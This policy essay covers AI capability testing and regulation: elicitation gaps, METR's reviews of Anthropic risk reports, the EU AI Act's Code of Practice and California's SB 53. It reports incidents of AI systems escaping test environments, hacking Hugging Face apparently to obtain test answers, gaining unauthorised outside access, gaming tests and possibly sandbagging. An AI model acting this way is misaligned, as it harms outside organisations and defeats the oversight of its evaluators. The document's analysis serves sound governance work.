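A model can show abilities that tests missed if it gets more computing power while answering, which lets it reason for longer or make several attempts. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a method that repeatedly combines candidate answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the effect still matters for any test with a token cap, such as AISI's measurements of task length.

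Developers and users can also build a scaffold, a program that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown flaw that attackers could exploit. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for cyber espionage. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on language models add little to what the model can already do. But once somebody publishes a scaffold that adds a lot, anyone can easily copy it.

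A user may also have data or equipment that the developer lacks, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Citing Davidson's review, Goemans and colleagues say specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. Developers can't test their models with data they have never seen, so they have little idea how large this gain might be.

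Even a complete theory of how abilities emerge from training would therefore not make testing before release complete. It could predict what the base model will do with a given prompt, tools and token budget, but not which tools people will build next year. Goemans and colleagues think gains from extra computing power will be the easiest to forecast, because scaling laws for them are beginning to appear. Gains from a new scaffold are harder to forecast, because there is no obvious quantity against which to plot a trend. They also depend on the model, since a complex scaffold that is useless with a weak model may be very effective with a strong one. An allowance based on last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

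One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so testing those models remains the best way to find new dangers. Goemans and colleagues agree that this testing should continue, but reply that non-model gains also make weaker, widely available models more capable, which gives more people access to a dangerous ability even if the best system gets no better. These gains matter especially for capability thresholds, because a model that was safely below one when tested may later cross it.

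### METR's review of a risk report

Tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Their *International AI Safety Report* also says reliable testing has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Some models recognise when they are being tested and may act differently.

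A developer has to combine test results with other evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did this for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. It listed as a limitation that abilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

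In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

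Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The reviewers' agreement depends on claims about what the models can't do, which are the hardest kind to support by testing. Only months earlier, METR had been unable to find an upper limit for Mythos 5, one of the models in the report. The reassurance may also be short-lived. A more capable model would weaken the main reason for it, and the reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the increase in risk.

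METR had raised a similar problem with Anthropic's February report, which covered the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that models had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Staff who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses, but 16 people in one company are a small and hardly independent sample. METR had much greater access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

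### Standards, margins and retests

A test rule could set a standard for elicitation. Nobody can find the most that a model could ever do, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker with certain resources could get out of it in a certain time. A rule might specify a criminal group with $100,000 and three months, and require testers to switch off the safeguards, allow a token budget that matches the group's resources, and try fine-tuning. This would make it harder for a developer to pass a model by putting little effort into the tests. But the tests would cost more, and the specification would need regular updates as computing gets cheaper and scaffolds improve.

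Outsiders would also have to check that the testers had met the standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies don't yet make standardised claims that outsiders can verify about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. Developers could also work with national security agencies to test models with restricted data. These tests would reveal gains a company can't measure alone, but the results might not apply to other secret data, and the public probably couldn't see them.

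Developers can also leave a safety margin by applying safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. If an attack becomes worrying at a 50% success rate and new tools have often doubled success rates, a developer could apply them at 25%. METR's November finding shows how this can work. If a model crosses an early warning threshold while the risk is still low, the company has time to prepare.

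A margin burdens users of models that aren't yet dangerous, because safeguards such as Anthropic's biology filters also block legitimate work. It is also hard to decide how large a margin should be. Davidson and colleagues' figures would support a margin of anywhere from fivefold to more than twentyfold in training compute. A thousandfold margin, to allow for specialised data, would include models that people have used for years without serious harm.

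Retesting would let developers use smaller margins, because they could respond to new gains as they appear. A rule could require a new test when a developer changes the model, raises its token limit, gives it new tools or lets customers fine-tune it. AISI's tests of a later version of Mythos Preview show why changes to a model call for retesting. Developments outside the company could also trigger a test. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques, then retesting released models with them. This monitoring takes staff time, will produce false alarms and won't catch a scaffold that its builders keep secret.

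A developer can also retest at regular intervals. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising than assessing one model when it is released to the public, partly because they can cover models that only the company's own staff use. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 2.4-fold between assessments six months apart. More frequent assessments would allow less growth between them but take testers away from building the harder tasks that METR says it needs.

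Safeguards need retesting too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a gap in the company's automatic filters for known chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months.

Companies that build products on top of a model could do some of this work, since they know their own tools best. Goemans and colleagues would ask this only of companies whose systems are much more capable than the base model, but a regulator would have trouble finding them among the thousands that add nothing dangerous. If a retest finds a new danger in a closed model, its developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model. If the model is open, the finding is useful only as a warning to those who run other defences, such as software maintainers and the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

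## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Safety margins, retests and standards for elicitation already appear in European rules. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems for particular uses, such as hiring, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models "with systemic risk". MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* summarises a systemic risk as one that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

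### How the Act selects models

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission can judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage available from Mishcon de Reya, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares a model with the best ones of its time without naming any specific abilities.

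Nobody can make that comparison before a model exists, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the example threshold that Anderljung and colleagues discussed, and it would cover the model ten times Chinchilla's size. A developer plans its training compute in advance, so it can know before training starts that the rules will apply. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing.

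Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer can then contest the presumption by arguing that, given its capabilities, the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

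Evidence about a model's capabilities can therefore override the threshold in either direction. A company above the threshold has a good reason to collect this evidence and send it to the Commission, but a company below it does not, so the Commission must discover for itself that a smaller model is unusually capable. It may well do so late. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

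### The argument over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as a first filter. Compute correlates with ability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Other measures lack at least one of these advantages. A benchmark score requires a finished model, and the number of users is known only after release. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it to decide which models to examine more closely, then choose safeguards based on the results.

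Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that compute thresholds as governments have set them are shortsighted and likely to fail. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and smaller models often overtake larger ones. In her view, a fixed threshold assumes more knowledge than anyone has about which abilities appear at which scale. She prefers thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk.

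The two positions are closer than they look, because the Act mostly uses compute as a first filter, which is what Heim and Koessler recommend. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations leads to an assessment, and if the model isn't dangerous, the company has wasted some money and staff time. Hooker's objection is much stronger for the models that the filter misses. Nobody has to assess those unless the Commission designates them, so the threshold needs to be low enough to miss very few dangerous models.

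Better training methods have made this harder since 2024. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, would match one that took about 8 × 10^25 at the start. The largest companies also keep increasing their compute, so the same model would be further behind the best ones.

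Whether the threshold should go up or down then depends on its purpose. It should go down as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger, such as real help with a biological weapon, but up if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, as the definition in Recital 111 suggests. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", but that phrase doesn't specify a direction. The figure was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026.

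Longer reasoning also weakens the link between training compute and ability. The Act counts operations that improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, but not those the model performs while answering users. The Qwen3 model that matched larger reasoning models by combining candidate answers has only 4 billion parameters. A model of that size would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, about 300 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. No plausible compute threshold would cover the Qwen3 model, though one might cover the larger models it matched.

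Verification has also proved harder than Heim and Koessler suggest. None of the closed 2026 systems in Costa's audit had a public compute estimate. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results.

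### From the duty to the Code

Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft, as CSET explains.

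The article does not specify the protocols. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, with Anderljung among the vice-chairs. Signing the Code is voluntary. Following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive proof.

A signatory begins by writing a safety framework, similar to the ones that Stelling and colleagues scored. The framework sets out risk tiers, which are equivalent to capability thresholds, and the safeguards for each. For each risk with tiers, the company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Judging by Todd's results, many such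 forecasts from 2025 would have given dates that were too late, but a written forecast lets officials check how wrong a company tends to be.

### Four named risks and a search for others

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

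METR organised a sample framework around the same four risks while the Code was still a draft. These risks overlap heavily with the dangers that Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023.

The company must then look for further risks. It lists possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. To do this, it considers incidents, near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) and its scientific panel. It analyses the nature and sources of each possible risk and decides which ones are systemic. For each of these, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

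This search starts from harms, so it is more manageable than a search through everything a model can do. Someone considering threats to fundamental rights, for example, might think of racial bias in courts and then run a test like Ganguli and colleagues' experiment with criminal defendants. The method still depends on someone making that connection.

### Testing, elicitation and the decision to release

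The tests must be at least state of the art and suited to the model and the risk. The Code suggests question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by expert testers and uplift studies, but doesn't require any of them. It does require open-ended testing, meant to reveal "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", so developers must look for capabilities that no theory predicts.

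The Code's elicitation standard resembles the one Goemans and colleagues suggest. Testers should at least match what a realistic attacker in the relevant scenario could get out of the model, using tools, extra computing time, better prompts and fine-tuning. They should also use methods that reduce the chance of a model hiding its abilities during a test. Companies report how they elicited the model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official reading those samples might notice that a model kept failing because of a broken tool, which the official couldn't tell from the score alone.

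The company then compares the results with its tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and there must always be at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a company can't run out of tiers as its models improve. The company also adds a safety margin to account for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code doesn't say how wide the margin should be. The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary.

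Before release, the AI Office receives a report justifying the decision to release the model. One of the report's more useful parts describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2, although the public may never see the report.

### Similar models and changes after release

To avoid repeating every test for each minor version, the Code relaxes some duties, such as giving outside evaluators access, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and no known change would materially increase the risk.

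This works well only when the benchmarks aren't saturated. Even then, models with equal scores can have different skills, as the experiments with random seeds suggest. The condition about known changes gives little protection against this, since the only change might be the seed.

After release, companies monitor how people use the model and give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must update the report if something undermines their justification, such as further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. For their most capable models, they normally provide an update at least every six months. These provisions cover many of the ways people can make a finished model more capable, provided the company hears about them.

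| Choice | What the Act and Code fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | A presumption above 10^25 operations, and a power to designate others | How the Commission will notice a capable model below the threshold |
| Which abilities | Four named risks | All further risks, and the level of ability that defines each tier |
| How to test | State-of-the-art methods, open-ended testing, elicitation that matches realistic attackers | The particular tests, the number of attempts and the computing budget |
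| What follows | No release unless the company finds the risk acceptable | How much risk is acceptable, and how wide the safety margin must be |

The EU rules cover more dangers than the US order, which bases coverage on a cyber benchmark, and they attach a firmer consequence to the result. But they leave nearly all the measurements to the company. One advantage is that the phrase "state of the art" stays current, whereas a law that had named CyberGym in 2025 would have needed rewriting within a year. However, a company and a regulator can disagree about what the phrase currently requires, and no published test exists to settle the argument.

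### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release. It can intervene, but companies don't need its approval for each new model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

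The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this timetable. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the package postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The official text of Article 51 shows no amendment. While legislators were negotiating the package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

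Technical standards are much less advanced than the legal powers. The Act lets companies rely on a code of practice until a harmonised European standard is available. In early December 2026, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still described companies' options as signing the Code or meeting its requirements some other way. The Commission has adopted procedural rules for its own evaluations, on matters such as access through a programming interface (Sorainen), but these rules don't establish which test reveals which danger.

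The AI Office is also still working out how outsiders should test models. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company over an extended period. The workshop's questions include what access these evaluators need, who should grade them, and which risks they could assess best. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that such access can matter a lot, since unpublished examples changed the reviewers' view of the company's monitoring.

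The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The most serious cases concern two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent the two companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Office asked them for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments.

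*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission had not opened any, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Its threats have so far gone further than its actions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September another spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

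The companies may have a defence, because the definition of a general-purpose model in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The exclusion would protect an unreleased model better than one already on the market that its developer was retesting. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that OpenAI's Sol was one of the models involved, and a limited release of Sol had begun in June. The case could therefore depend on when the breach happened and whether Sol was on the EU market by then.

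A broad reading of the exclusion would leave a serious gap in the testing rules. Testers have to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities before release, so those abilities can first cause harm during the test. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risk throughout development, but the Code can't extend the Act's reach.

### Enforcing a duty to find unlisted risks

None of this yet tests the duty to look for risks beyond the Code's list, because loss of control and cyberattacks are both on it. That duty is harder to enforce because, although officials can prove from missing records that a company skipped the search, they have no agreed measure of whether a search that found nothing was good enough.

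The duty is easiest to enforce when someone else has already found the risk. Signatories must consider incidents, similar models and warnings from the AI Office, so once one developer discovers a new risk, the others have to check for it. A company that ignored a published finding about a competitor's model would have little excuse. The first developer to build a model with that risk gets no such warning, and a fine would be hard to justify if it searched honestly but missed the risk.

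Companies also have a reason to search lightly for risks, because each additional one they identify requires scenarios, tests and criteria for acceptable risk, and may cause a delay. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies' plans for such searches low scores, which suggests that few companies had much practice when enforcement began. Officials may find it easier to focus on what they can check from documents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for example, contains a detailed checklist for deciding who inside a company is responsible for risk.

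A regulator could roughly estimate how many risks a search has missed by having two teams examine the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 12 risks, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's risks. If the teams worked independently, its 10 risks are probably about a third of all the risks such teams could find, which would put the total at about 30. The two lists contain 18 different risks, so about 12 would still be missing. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. However, evaluators with similar training tend to notice the same things, which would make the search look more complete than it was. The estimate also can't include risks that neither team had any chance of finding.

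Another check would be to secretly train an unusual ability into a model and see whether a company's testers find it. If they did, it would show that their method can reveal that kind of ability, though one that hadn't been planted might be harder to find. Both checks need skilled people, and in late July the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36. A report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

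## California's SB 53 and other duties that leave the tests to the developer

The EU's Code of Practice leaves the choice of tests to companies, and a California law gives them even more freedom. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a method for managing severe risks, but it doesn't prescribe any tests.

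### Which companies and which dangers

The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so it can work out beforehand whether the law will apply. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

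SB 53 gives no California official the power the European Commission has to designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The model must also do at least one of the following:

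- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is narrower than it looks. The cyberattack clause may not apply to a criminal who uses a model to write exploits but directs the attack personally, because that counts as human oversight. The definition also omits harmful manipulation, one of the EU's four risks. Finally, it requires a risk to be "foreseeable", but no theory predicts which abilities will emerge. A company whose model surprised everyone could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk, although its competitors could hardly say the same about their next models.

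### What a developer must publish and report

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing risks from the company's own use of its models. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

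When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The company may publish it on the day of release, so outsiders may have no time to object before people start using the model.

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments for models that only its own staff use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

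Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, and only against large developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement or not following the developer's own framework. Each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer.

SB 53 settles only one of the four choices involved in every test rule, namely which models it covers. It names some dangers, but each company decides what level of capability is too dangerous. The law sets no rules for test methods, computing budgets or numbers of attempts, and a company can comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. The company also decides how to respond to a bad test result and doesn't have to delay the model. The state can penalise a company only for breaking its own rules, misleading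 people or failing to publish and report what the law requires.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). KPMG (2026) describes the version enacted in late 2025 as similar to California's, with duties to publish safety information and report incidents. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that only the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, and that New York's law has no protections for whistleblowers. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law's section on frameworks. An audit could therefore reveal that a company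 skipped a test it had promised, but a company could pass after promising very little.

### Why a legislature might regulate the process

Supporters of SB 53 start from what they call the evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. (One of the Carnegie report's writers has since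 joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory behind such rules in a 2003 article on management-based regulation, which distinguished rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in. A regulator can prescribe an action, such as fitting a particular filter. It can limit an outcome, such as the amount of pollution. Or it can require firms to plan for themselves how they will reach a public goal. Prescribing an action works well when firms are alike and the regulator knows what they should do, and limiting an outcome works well when the regulator can measure it. When neither approach works, Coglianese and Lazer favour making firms plan, because firms know their own operations best. In food safety, for example, a processor identifies where contamination could enter its production line, sets controls at those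 points and keeps records.

Frontier AI fits this theory fairly well. Regulators can't prescribe a way of training that prevents dangerous abilities, since nobody knows one. They also can't easily measure the outcome, because catastrophes are rare and a trial of how much a model helps novices takes months. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

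A failed safety plan can be harder to detect in AI than in food processing. An inspector can test a batch of fish and discover that a processor's plan has failed, but an AI company's plan for preventing biological attacks might look successful for years because nobody had attempted one. Coglianese and Lazer recognised that firms may write poor plans or fail to follow them, so a process duty needs someone who can judge the plans. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

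### Companies that set their own bar

Critics object that a company can satisfy SB 53 by promising little. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee calls the law's approach "very light-touch". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a policy brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

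Stelling and colleagues gave company frameworks low scores, which supports this criticism. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could score much higher by copying one another's practices.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
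| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The frameworks are also hard to compare or enforce. Many companies say they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so if all of them lowered their standards together, none would break its promise. Some companies have weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53 should help with that, since it requires companies to publish a justification for such changes, but its penalties may encourage vagueness. The state can fine a company that promises 1,000 test runs and does 900, but if the company had promised only "appropriate testing", the state would have to prove that 900 runs were inappropriate.

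SB 53 also does little to improve companies' plans to look for unlisted dangers, on which most scored near zero. Signatories to the EU Code must search for further kinds of risk, but none of SB 53's ten subjects is such a search. A California developer could comply fully without ever testing its model on a task outside the listed dangers.

### The first year of enforcement

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a developer had violated it. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cyber risk. The group said OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in that category but released it without those safeguards. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that the possible violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI replied that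 its framework required the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, and admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune reported. If the case went to court, a judge would have to interpret an unclear rule that OpenAI had written for itself.

A company's own threshold can still change what the company does. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had found an upcoming model, Astra, to have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber ability, and had paused some internal work on it until security was stronger. The pause, which came before release, is what supporters of frameworks hope for. It is weaker evidence for the law, because OpenAI already had a framework when its commitments were voluntary.

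In the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face for some two and a half days, apparently to get the answers to a cyber test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In August, a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

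*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The laws of California, New York and Illinois define the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and it must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack arguably met some of these conditions, but it is doubtful that it met all of them. A company may also need a full investigation to find out whether its model deceived it, although a report should give the state exactly this information. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt.

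The public instead learned the details from OpenAI and from outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI allowed to investigate. Mission Local reports that the researchers' inquiry covered 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

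On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws may suit the case better, because Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and SB 53 provides only for fines. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and withheld information from investigators. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

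No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). But if the figures are right, an inquiry that began after an attack on another company uncovered about 50 incidents that the public had not heard of. SB 53's regular reports were supposed to give the state this kind of evidence earlier. The Office of Emergency Services may have received useful confidential summaries, but its first public report on incidents isn't due until January 2027.

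### Duties that begin before training

A stricter law could involve the state earlier. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

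*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions for governing advanced AI: national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on access to AI chips, and a joint AI project between the United States and its allies. National regulation would begin by requiring developers to notify the government before a very large training run. Later, developers would also have to submit a safety case, and eventually the regulator might have to approve the run. After training, independent tests would inform a second decision, on whether to release the model. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to AI chips.

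A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to make one. A regulator judges the company's argument, whereas under SB 53 it only checks that the company followed its own plan. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument for AI: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

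An argument that a model lacks an ability might run like this:

1. The model failed all 300 attempts at a simulated attack on a small company's network.
2. Its success rate in that simulation is therefore below 1%, with 95% confidence.
3. Real networks of this kind are at least as hard to attack as the simulated one.
4. The testers got as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could.
5. The model did not deliberately do badly.
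6. No new tool or technique will make the model much better at such attacks before the next assessment.
7. An attacker using the model against a small company's network will therefore succeed less than 1% of the time.

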